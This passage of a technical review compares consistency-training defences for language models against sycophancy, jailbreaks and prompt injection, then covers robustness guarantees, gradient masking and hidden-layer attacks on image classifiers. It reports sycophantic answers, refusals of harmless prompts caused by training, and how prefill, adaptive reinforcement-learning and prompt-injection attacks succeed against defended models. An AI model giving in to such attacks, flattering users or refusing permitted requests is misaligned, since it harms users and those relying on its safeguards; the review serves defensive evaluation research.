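The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without patching, 65% with patching at one middle layer and 86% with patching at all layers. The paper attributes the remaining 14% to factual mistakes and to the model rereading the user's suggestion while writing its answer, after patching had stopped.

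This experiment simulates a model that has reached a matching loss of zero. Actual training achieved less, with the same model avoiding sycophancy 64.0% of the time after ACT. If the two tests are comparable, training produced about 40% of the improvement from full patching.

Part of the shortfall may come from the choice of tokens. The paper describes patching at every position in the prompt, but Irpan, Turner and colleagues say in a blog post about the work that they patched only the shared final tokens. Patching every position would also overwrite the activations of the user's suggestion, which ACT leaves in place. If they did patch every position, 86% would be too high an upper bound for ACT.

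They also compared training all the layers with training only the later half. The model avoided sycophancy 64.0% of the time when all the layers were trained and 60.0% when only the later half were. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 58.6% and 60.0% respectively, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Siddiqui and Breuel also tested the choice of which weights to update, in image classifiers. Freezing the early layers did much less damage here than in their tests, since training the later half alone gave about 11 of the 15 points of improvement.

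### ACT and output-level training

The main alternative to ACT is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. BCT matches responses instead of activations. The original model $\pi_0$ writes a response $y$ to the plain prompt, and fine-tuning trains the adapted model $\pi_\theta$ to give the same response to the altered prompt:

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x'), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x).$$

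Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger commercial model, with its reasoning mode turned off. ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally well. On jailbreaks they differed a lot, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show:

| Training | Successful attacks | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
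| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The benign requests look harmful but aren't. On one of the two attack benchmarks, ClearHarm, BCT reduced the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%.

BCT's advantage in safety is clear, but ACT's advantage in helpfulness is less certain. The benign tests had only 191 prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals, 81.8% to 94.2% for ACT and 66.5% to 83.8% for BCT, overlap slightly. Irpan and colleagues also chose each method's learning rate by a score that combined safety and helpfulness. Some other BCT runs preserved more helpfulness but improved safety less, so the table may exaggerate how much BCT reduces helpfulness.

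Combining the matching loss with BCT gave nearly the same result as BCT alone. The matching loss had a weight of only $10^{-4}$, and Irpan and colleagues suspect it had little effect because BCT's gradients were much larger.

During sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model less sycophantic while increasing the distance between its activations on plain and altered prompts. ACT kept those activations close but hardly reduced BCT's loss.

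Both methods get their targets from the current model, so the targets stay up to date when developers change how it should behave. Training on older answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo made models less accurate on MMLU than BCT did, but it wasn't consistently worse at preventing jailbreaks. In the blog post, Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT overall. It is simpler to run because it doesn't need access to activations.

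### Reasoning models and adaptive attacks

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) reached a different conclusion. They tested five open models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. BCT trains the model to reproduce the whole chain, which can run to thousands of tokens, whereas ACT trains only the activations just before the reasoning starts.

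The fixed attacks used one prepared rewrite of each harmful request. For the adaptive attacks, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts per request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. Each cell gives the percentage without a defence, with ACT and with BCT, in that order. Lower is better for attacks and higher is better for MMLU.

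| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7 |

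Under adaptive attack, ACT was more robust than BCT on four models and equally robust on GPT-OSS-20B. It also lowered MMLU accuracy more, by an average of 5.0 points compared with 1.7 for BCT.

The adaptive attacks were probably a good deal weaker than the strongest possible ones. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the trained attacker succeeded on only 36% of requests despite having 40 attempts, while the fixed rewrites succeeded on 51%. Shah and colleagues also didn't test attackers who can use the model's gradients.

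Several differences, including the models' use of reasoning, could explain why ACT did better here than in the work of Irpan and colleagues. Shah and colleagues suspected that BCT teaches a model to pair a refusal with cautious reasoning, so that it may comply if an attack changes the reasoning. To test this, they replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning in favour of compliance, written by the undefended model. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models lost their robustness.

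The two studies also matched different tokens. In one, the altered requests were complete rewrites that shared no wording with the plain ones, so the prompts had only about six formatting tokens in common, all at the end. Irpan and colleagues could match the request itself whenever the added text came before it. If the shared ending has 60 tokens, the last six account for only a tenth of the terms in the loss. Matching only those six concentrates training on the point where the model is about to respond, which may matter most for refusal. Neither study tested this by varying only the matched tokens.

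Some of Shah and colleagues' training choices favoured ACT. They tuned the adapter for each model under ACT but used a single recipe for BCT. They also added a loss on harmless prompts to both methods, which for ACT is the clean-input penalty. Irpan and colleagues used no such loss and tuned the learning rate for every method.

The harder test can't be the whole explanation, because ACT also did better under fixed attacks on three of the five models. The two studies also measured helpfulness differently. Shah and colleagues used MMLU, which doesn't test whether a defended model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. ACT's low attack rates on these models may therefore come with more refusals of harmless requests, which the table doesn't show.

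A further experiment gives some reason to suspect this. Shah and colleagues averaged ACT's changes to the final tokens' activations into a single direction. Adding enough of this direction to the undefended Qwen3-8B made it refuse every jailbreak, and subtracting it from the ACT model reduced refusals to 1%. But at that strength, the undefended model also refused 21% of harmless prompts. The figure was 56% for Qwen3-1.7B. On the other three models, the effect was only partial.

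ACT may therefore have taught these models partly to refuse, not just to ignore the disguise. Every harmful pair has a refusal as its target, so a model could match those targets equally well by learning either behavior. Only the loss on harmless prompts penalizes excessive refusal.

ACT was much less effective against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model is supposed to process, such as a web page. With eight attempts per example, adaptive attacks succeeded on 37% to 96% of examples against ACT and 43% to 98% against BCT. ACT did better than BCT on four of the five models, but neither method gave strong protection.

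### Matching MLP and attention states

A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which transforms each token's vector separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) match these parts instead of the residual stream.

Their MLP version (MLPCT) compares the values inside each MLP just after its nonlinear function, using angular distance. Their attention version (AttCT) compares how each attention head distributes its attention over the tokens. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

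$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

If a head splits its attention 90/10 between two words in the plain prompt and 50/50 in the altered one, the divergence is about 0.10. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and the maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Both versions match all layers and train only low-rank adapters on the attention weights, so the frozen reference is the same model with its adapters switched off.

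The table gives average sycophancy results for five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The middle column shows how much a user's suggestion raises the chance that the model picks the suggested wrong answer. The last column comes from a different benchmark, on which a model without sycophancy would score 50%.

| Training | Effect of the suggestion | Sycophancy on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
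| None | 28.9 points | 90% |
| BCT | 23.6 points | 79% |
| ACT | 1.1 points | 80% |
| MLPCT | 5.9 points | 84% |
| AttCT | 0.5 points | 84% |

Matching activations almost eliminated the effect of a suggestion on multiple-choice questions like those in training. It helped much less on the other benchmark, so what the models learned seems fairly specific to one kind of question. BCT's result in the middle column is weak, although Irpan and colleagues found it about as good as ACT. The training settings may explain the difference.

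AttCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm from 35% to 27% on average, while MLPCT and BCT had almost no effect. Gautam and colleagues also list jailbreak results for ACT, but say elsewhere in the paper that they didn't test it on jailbreaks, so those figures aren't reliable.

AttCT made one model, Qwen3-4B, less safe. It complied with 6% of the ClearHarm attacks before training and 27% afterwards. Gautam and colleagues used the same kind of filter as Irpan and colleagues, and only 65 of 400 requests passed it for Qwen3-4B because the model already refused nearly everything. Training for 500 steps on so few examples may have damaged behaviour that was already good.

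Activation matching also provides no training signal for some attacks. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's response, and the model continues from there. The prompt comes before the attacker's text, so its activations are the same with and without the attack, and the matching loss on the prompt is zero. BCT trains on the response and reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero.

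Activation matching can sometimes protect against prefill attacks, even though prefill examples are useless for training it. MLPCT trained on sycophancy lowered the success rate of prefill attacks on Gemma 3 27B from 52% to 34%. When Shah and colleagues gave the ACT version of Qwen3-8B both compliant reasoning and the first sentence of a compliant answer, it still refused all 82 requests.

In long conversations where a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers, some Gemma models begin to write responses that resemble distress. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT all made this worse, while BCT nearly eliminated it. The plain prompt contains only the original question, so most of the conversation has no clean activations to match.

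ACT, MLPCT and AttCT seem to make similar changes inside the model. Gautam and colleagues measured how each method shifted Gemma 3 4B's activations on 300 questions containing a misleading suggestion. On average, these three methods shifted activations in similar directions, while BCT's average shift was unrelated to theirs in the attention and MLP outputs and partly opposite in the deeper layers. Some similarity is expected because each layer computes its attention and MLP values from the residual stream.

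### On-policy consistency training

BCT trains on responses written by the original model, so the adapted model never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by letting the adapted model write the responses. At each step, the adapted model $\pi_\theta$ responds to the altered prompt, and the frozen original $\pi_0$ scores every token of that response as if it were answering the plain prompt:

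$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x') - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x).$$

Training reduces the average of $\delta_t$. Suppose the user suggests a wrong answer, and the adapted model gives it a probability of 60%, while the original model gives it 10% on the plain prompt. Then $\delta_t = \ln 6 \approx 1.8$, and training makes that answer less likely. If the adapted model gives the right answer 30% and the original gives it 80%, $\delta_t$ is about $-1.0$, and training makes the right answer more likely.

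On-policy consistency training (OPCT) matches output probabilities, not activations. It therefore doesn't need the two prompts to share any tokens.

Han and colleagues tested three reasoning models for sycophancy. Before training, the models chose the wrong answer the user suggested on 15.4% of questions. This fell to 11.2% after offline training in the style of BCT and to 8.1% after OPCT. The models chose the same wrong answer on 5.7% of questions even without a suggestion, so the suggestion accounted for 9.7 points before training, 5.5 after offline training and 2.4 after OPCT.

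The sycophancy training had no correctness filter. When the original model already preferred the suggested wrong answer on the plain prompt, OPCT trained the adapted model to keep that preference. Neither kind of training had much effect on the 5.7% of errors that occur without a suggestion.

Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded on at most 1.2% of requests against models trained with OPCT and on 0% to 17% against those trained with BCT, depending on the model. These figures come from the detailed results for each model, which don't match the BCT averages in the abstract and main text. Han and colleagues didn't compare OPCT with ACT. They also used a higher judge score than Shah and colleagues as the threshold for a successful attack, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

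OPCT sometimes reduced other abilities considerably. After jailbreak training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 80.8% to 59.2% on a set of mathematics problems. BCT reduced accuracy further on the science questions, to 16.7%, and by about the same amount on the mathematics problems, to 57.4%. Training with OPCT also takes much longer, because the model has to write new responses at every step.

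### When the added text matters

All these methods train a model to respond as if the added text weren't there, which is right for a misleading suggestion but wrong for useful information. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy before asking which antibiotic to take, the model should change its answer. A model could fit the training pairs by learning to recognize misleading text or by giving less weight to everything before the question, and the matching loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

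Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and found little sign of it, but their tests weren't designed to detect it. MMLU questions have no surrounding context, and the tests with benign requests measured only whether the model refused, not whether it used the details it was given.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Gautam and colleagues placed facts about a person's life before a question. Such facts can lead a model to answer as if it were that person, which is dangerous if the person is a notorious dictator. MLPCT and BCT both prevented this. But in a summary of the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues report that the MLPCT model could no longer use biographical context constructively, even when the person was harmless. The BCT model still could. So could the AttCT model, which suggests that the harm depends on which activations training matches, though AttCT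 gave only partial protection.

In Shah and colleagues' prompt-injection experiments, a model has to use supplied material while ignoring any instructions hidden in it. After ACT training, accuracy on these tasks without an attack fell by 11.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.7 for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 2.0 and 8.2 on MMLU. The other three models lost less than three points on the tasks. Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-OSS-20B may have become worse at using supplied material in particular, although the tasks could also be more sensitive than MMLU to general damage to a model.

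Output-level training can also produce unwanted behavior. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to respond calmly after repeated rejection, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. A model should stay engaged under pressure from an impatient user, but not when the request is harmful.

Researchers could address this by applying the clean-input penalty to prompts that contain useful context. The original and adapted models would both receive the patient's allergy in the prompt, and the penalty would grow if the adapted model stopped using it. Shah and colleagues already apply this penalty to ordinary harmless prompts, so including useful remarks would only require different data. To test the change directly, researchers could add both useful and misleading remarks to the same questions and check that only the useful ones change the answer.

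## What a small activation gap guarantees, and how such defences are attacked

A small matching loss doesn't by itself make a network robust. Whether a shift in the activations changes the predicted class depends on the shift's size and direction, and on the distance from the clean activation to the nearest class boundary.

### The margin condition

The last layer computes a score for each class, $z_j = w_j^\top a + b_j$, from the final activation $a$. Papers call these scores logits. If $y$ is the class with the highest score, its lead over another class $j$ is the logit margin:

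$$M_j = z_y - z_j = (w_y - w_j)^\top a + b_y - b_j.$$

When a perturbation moves the activation by $r$, this lead changes by $(w_y - w_j)^\top r$. The worst case is a movement directly against $w_y - w_j$, which lowers the lead by $\|w_y - w_j\|_2\,\|r\|_2$. Class $j$ therefore can't overtake $y$ as long as

$$\|r\|_2 < \frac{M_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|_2}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the activation to the boundary between the two classes. With a margin of 3 and a norm of 2, this distance is 1.5. Moving the activation by 1 lowers the margin by at most 2, so the class still leads by at least 1. Moving it by 2 can lower the margin by 4, which would put the other class ahead by 1.

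With more than two classes, the smallest of these distances is the one that matters, and it doesn't always belong to the runner-up. If a third class trails by 4 and the norm for that pair is 4, its boundary is only 1 away.

Mousavi and colleagues derive the same condition for their speech encoders and note that it is sufficient but not necessary. Most movements larger than 1.5 would do no harm. In a layer with 512 entries, a movement of 2 in a random direction typically changes the lead by only about 0.18, but an attacker looks for the direction that lowers the lead most.

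In activation matching, $r$ is the difference between the adapted model's activation on the attacked input and the reference activation. The condition preserves the answer that the reference activation produces, even if that answer is wrong. If fine-tuning has changed the final layer, engineers have to calculate the margin with the new weights.

The size of the activation gap means little without the margin, because activations with larger norms both move further and lie further from the decision boundary. This may be why the gap Zhou and colleagues measured for AFD predicted robustness poorly.

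The condition also applies to methods that match scores. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that an answer can change only if the margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance the scores move. With a margin of 3, any movement below about 2.12 cannot change the answer. They also measured how far the scores moved under mild changes, such as slight blur or a two-degree rotation. Among predictions with similar margins, this distance distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (0.515, where 0.5 is chance), so stable answers were hardly more likely to be right.

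### Why training doesn't guarantee it

The matching loss is an average, while the margin condition applies to each input separately. Suppose 100 images all have a safe distance of 1.5. One model moves 90 of them by 0.2 and the other ten by 2, for an average squared distance of 0.436. A second model moves every image by 0.8, for an average of 0.64. The first model has the lower loss, but ten of its images may change class, while all 100 are safe in the second model. Drift-TTA's bound has the same limitation because it also concerns an average mismatch.

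Training also measures the activation gap only on the perturbations that its attack finds. The largest gap found by PGD is a lower bound on the true maximum, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. If the attack is weak, the true maximum can be much larger than the gap it finds. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with single-step FGSM. At a budget of 2/255, the network had 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. When both training and testing used 8/255, it had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

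Training against even a good attack only covers perturbations up to the size used in training. FARE trained at 2/255 lost more than half of its robust accuracy when Nguyen and colleagues doubled the perturbation size.

A small gap in an early layer guarantees even less, because later layers can amplify it beyond the safe distance. Matching only the last layer avoids this problem. When Mousavi and colleagues did this, the last layer's activations moved less than with their other training methods, but the activations in most earlier layers moved more.

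### What a certified bound needs

A certified bound has to cover every allowed perturbation, including those no attack has found. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, give a simple way to get one. Suppose that around an input $x$, the layers before the final classifier stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, called a Lipschitz constant. If the classifier's answer is safe for activation movements below $m$, the whole network's answer is safe for input perturbations with

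$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{L}.$$

With $m = 1.5$ and $L = 10$, the input can safely move by 0.15, which is very little for an image. The usual attack can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, moving the image by 1.74. Certifying the answer against this attack would require $L$ below about 0.86.

The same argument applies to activation matching, with an added term for drift, which is the distance $\|g\|_2$ between the adapted model's clean activation and the reference. The attacked activation is at most $L\|\delta\|_2 + \|g\|_2$ from the reference. With a drift of 0.5, the safe input distance in the example falls to 0.10. Engineers can measure the drift for any input by running both models, but $L$ is hard to find.

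Khan and colleagues note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid but usually very loose bound. A small $L$ isn't enough either, since a collapsed network that gives the same output for every input has $L = 0$.

Khan and colleagues train their networks to have a small $L$ by adding random noise to training images and penalizing activations that move too far. On MNIST, their best network kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.20, while networks trained without the penalty almost completely failed. But they checked the stretching only at sampled points, so they describe the robustness as empirical, not certified. The matching loss has the same limitation, even if a strong attack chooses its points.

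Kalita and Singh offer a weaker guarantee that doesn't require $L$. They apply six mild changes to each image in an unlabelled calibration set and record the largest movement of the scores, multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. With 1,000 images and an allowed error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest value. A new image is certified if its margin exceeds the threshold, and the chance that an image is certified and still changes class is at most 5%.

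This limit held in all 84 runs. It relies on new images and perturbations resembling those used for calibration, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

### The failure of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing shows that testing a defence with a weak attack can be very misleading. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks on both clean and attacked images and penalised the squared distance between the two sets of class scores. They hoped this would also improve the networks' internal representations.

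The reported accuracy on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255, was 27.9% for logit pairing, 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier method. All the attacks were targeted, meaning that each was designed to produce one particular wrong class, and none took more than ten steps.

A few months later, Engstrom and colleagues tested an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

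Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but said their published figures came from different models, which they hadn't released. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% therefore isn't a comparison of two attacks on the same network.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) provides a cleaner comparison by testing another released model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, against increasingly strong attacks. The model's accuracy was 31.8% under ten-step PGD, 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when the attack also restarted from 100 random points.

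They also trained their own networks with and without logit pairing. In the table, the weak attack is ten-step PGD and the strong attack uses 400 steps and 100 restarts, both at 16/255. Each cell shows accuracy in percent under the weak attack, then under the strong one.

| Dataset and training images | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, half attacked | 18.6 → 7.3 | 21.8 → 10.5 |
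| CIFAR-10, all attacked | 16.0 → 6.7 | 19.0 → 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, half attacked | 25.1 → 9.4 | 26.3 → 13.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, all attacked | 25.5 → 16.3 | 25.4 → 16.5 |

Logit pairing seems to have added 3 to 4 points of robustness when half the training images were clean, but almost nothing when all of them were attacked. In the second row, the three-point benefit under the weak attack disappears under the strong one. Mosbach and colleagues warn that the remaining gains might come from making attacks harder to optimize.

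In activation matching, a small gap under the training attack can mean either that the network is stable or that the attack has stopped working. The ImageNet model was an example of the second. Engstrom and colleagues found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier around an image, so PGD needed more steps to reach a wrong answer. But at 16/255, the model was no more robust than an ordinary network.

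### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead attacks that follow them, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The loss may have many small peaks where an attack gets stuck, or the gradient may disappear.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks that failed for a purely numerical reason in networks that classify marks on voting ballots. Some of these networks output probabilities so close to 1 and 0 that the computer rounded them to exactly those values. The usual loss then had a gradient of zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. A modified loss fixed this.

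Matching losses can also encourage gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings except for the random seed. Some came out normally and others only looked robust:

| Test | Normal run | Misleading run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
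| Square Attack (no gradients) | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Someone who tested only with PGD would choose the misleading run, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack. The clearest warning sign is that Square Attack did far more damage than PGD. An attack with full access to the gradients shouldn't do worse than a random search unless the gradients are misleading.

With these settings, seven of ten runs had this problem. With a smaller batch, all ten did. Doubling either the batch size or the weight of the matching term reduced the number to zero. The problem was therefore common with some reasonable settings.

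Li and colleagues trace the problem to the way TRADES trains. The attack increases the difference between the outputs on clean and attacked images, and training reduces it. The network can reduce this difference by becoming stable or by making its gradients less useful to the attack. In some epochs, the network even classified attacked training images better than clean ones. FARE trains in a similar way but compares embeddings instead of outputs, so it needs the same check, although Li and colleagues tested only TRADES.

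They also measured whether the attack had finished its search. For an attacked image $x'$, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \big\langle x + \delta - x',\ \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x') \big\rangle.$$

FOSC is the largest further increase in the loss that the gradient predicts within the allowed budget. A value near zero means the attack has reached a point where the gradient predicts no further increase, and a large value means the attack stopped early. FOSC rose sharply in the misleading runs, and Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the training images when this happens. A low FOSC doesn't prove robustness, though, because a gradient rounded to zero also gives a FOSC of zero.

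Overestimates of robustness are common. Khan and colleagues note that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

### LAFEAT: attacks that use hidden layers

Standard attacks use only the network's final output to choose a perturbation. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) showed that the hidden layers can help an attacker find better perturbations. The attack trains a small classifier on the activations of a hidden layer while keeping the defended network frozen. It then searches for a perturbation that makes both this classifier and the network misclassify the input.

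*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had already reported that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks were still highly vulnerable to perturbations. Yu and colleagues then found that when they attacked one hidden layer of a normally trained network, the resulting differences grew in later layers. In several supposedly robust networks, attacking a hidden layer alone made many final answers wrong.

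Yu and colleagues tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10, most of them at 8/255. This selection shows accuracy as originally reported and under two attacks:

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, with extra data | 60.04% | 60.04% | 59.94% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Feature scattering | 60.60% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
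| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

LAFEAT was stronger than AutoAttack against all 20 defences, but usually by only a few tenths of a point. AutoAttack would also have revealed most of the large drops from the reported figures. A shorter version of LAFEAT, using at most 6,000 passes through the network per image instead of 8,300, also beat AutoAttack on every defence. When Yu and colleagues tested the parts of their attack separately, using hidden layers always improved it more than any other part.

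Feature scattering is the closest of these defences to activation matching, because its training attack maximizes the distance between clean and attacked features. Its robust accuracy fell almost 25 points from the reported figure, so using activations in the training attack doesn't ensure the attack is strong.

If no allowed perturbation moves the final activation far enough to violate the margin condition, attacking an earlier layer can't change the model's prediction. Hidden-layer attacks are still useful because they can find damaging perturbations that attacks based on the output's gradients miss. Robustness tests should therefore cover attacks on the layers whose activations are matched in training, as well as attacks on the output.

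Yu and colleagues also adversarially trained classifiers on the hidden layers together with the output. This raised clean accuracy from 79.56% to 83.53%, but accuracy under LAFEAT only from 41.05% to 41.26%. They present this as evidence that robust hidden layers make the whole network more robust, but a 0.2-point gain is too small to show that.

Attacks on hidden layers remain effective on newer models. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new attack on internal representations did more damage than output-level attacks on three undefended models.

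### Adaptive attacks on activation matching

The image results for ARREST and AFD come mainly from AutoAttack, which doesn't target the matched layers. Mousavi and colleagues tested their speech encoders with adaptive attacks. One was designed to reduce the distance to the nearest boundary, and another to move the activations as far as possible. The table shows Wav2Vec2's accuracy after both stages of their training.

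| Attack | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the classification loss | 69.5% | 73.1% | 40.5% | 34.7% |
| Reduce the distance to the boundary | 68.4% | 68.3% | 42.2% | 32.1% |
| Move the activations furthest | 76.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 44.3% |
| Shape the noise to be hard to hear | 79.5% | 86.3% | 53.0% | 45.8% |
| Any of the four | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% |

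Attacks that moved the activations as far as possible left accuracy 8 to 16 points higher than attacks that moved them towards a boundary. A test that only maximizes the activation gap would therefore make this defence look too strong. Maximizing the gap is less effective partly because a large movement may not be towards a boundary. Another reason may be that the encoder had trained against attacks that maximize movement, so it was most robust to them.

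The defence kept much of its accuracy under all four attacks, which is good evidence that its robustness is real. Mousavi and colleagues also checked that more steps and restarts didn't lower accuracy further. But they designed the attacks themselves, and an independent team might find stronger ones.

Adaptive attacks can also reverse which of two defences looks stronger. Shah and colleagues defended GPT-OSS-20B against prompt injection using activation matching and output matching. Fixed attacks on one benchmark succeeded 29.6% of the time against activation matching and 4.4% against output matching. Attacks trained against each defence succeeded 37.0% of the time against activation matching and 57.4% against output matching.

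### Tests for a new method

No single procedure detects gradient masking in every kind of system, according to the review *Auto-ART* (2026). A new activation-matching method should therefore pass several tests:

1. **A stronger attack than in training.** The evaluation should use more steps, several random restarts, and both targeted and untargeted attacks, and it should continue until extra steps no longer lower accuracy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a checklist by Carlini and colleagues that also calls for adaptive and varied attacks. For activation matching, these should include attacks on the matched layers and on the distance to the nearest boundary. An input should count as robustly classified only if the answer stays right under all of them.

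2. **Checks for gradient masking.** An attack without gradients shouldn't beat one with full access to them, and accuracy shouldn't rise when the attack gets a larger budget. Accuracy above the clean level is another warning sign. Since masking can depend on the random seed, researchers should check every trained network they report.

3. **Unseen perturbations.** Tests should include larger budgets, other kinds of attack, and corruptions left out of training. Averages can hide serious failures here. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 strengths on which accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing, even though average robustness had improved.

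4. **Clean accuracy.** Researchers should compare the adapted model with the original on ordinary inputs, including kinds of input that were rare or absent in the matching data. For an encoder, this means testing several tasks. Without this comparison, a network could appear stable simply because its activations carry less information.

5. **A control that matches only outputs.** The control should start from the same network and use the same data, training attack and number of updates, with its own tuned loss weight. A further run without any matching would show how much of the robustness comes from adversarial training alone. The difference between matching activations and matching outputs can be small, as it was for ARREST, so the comparison needs several random seeds.
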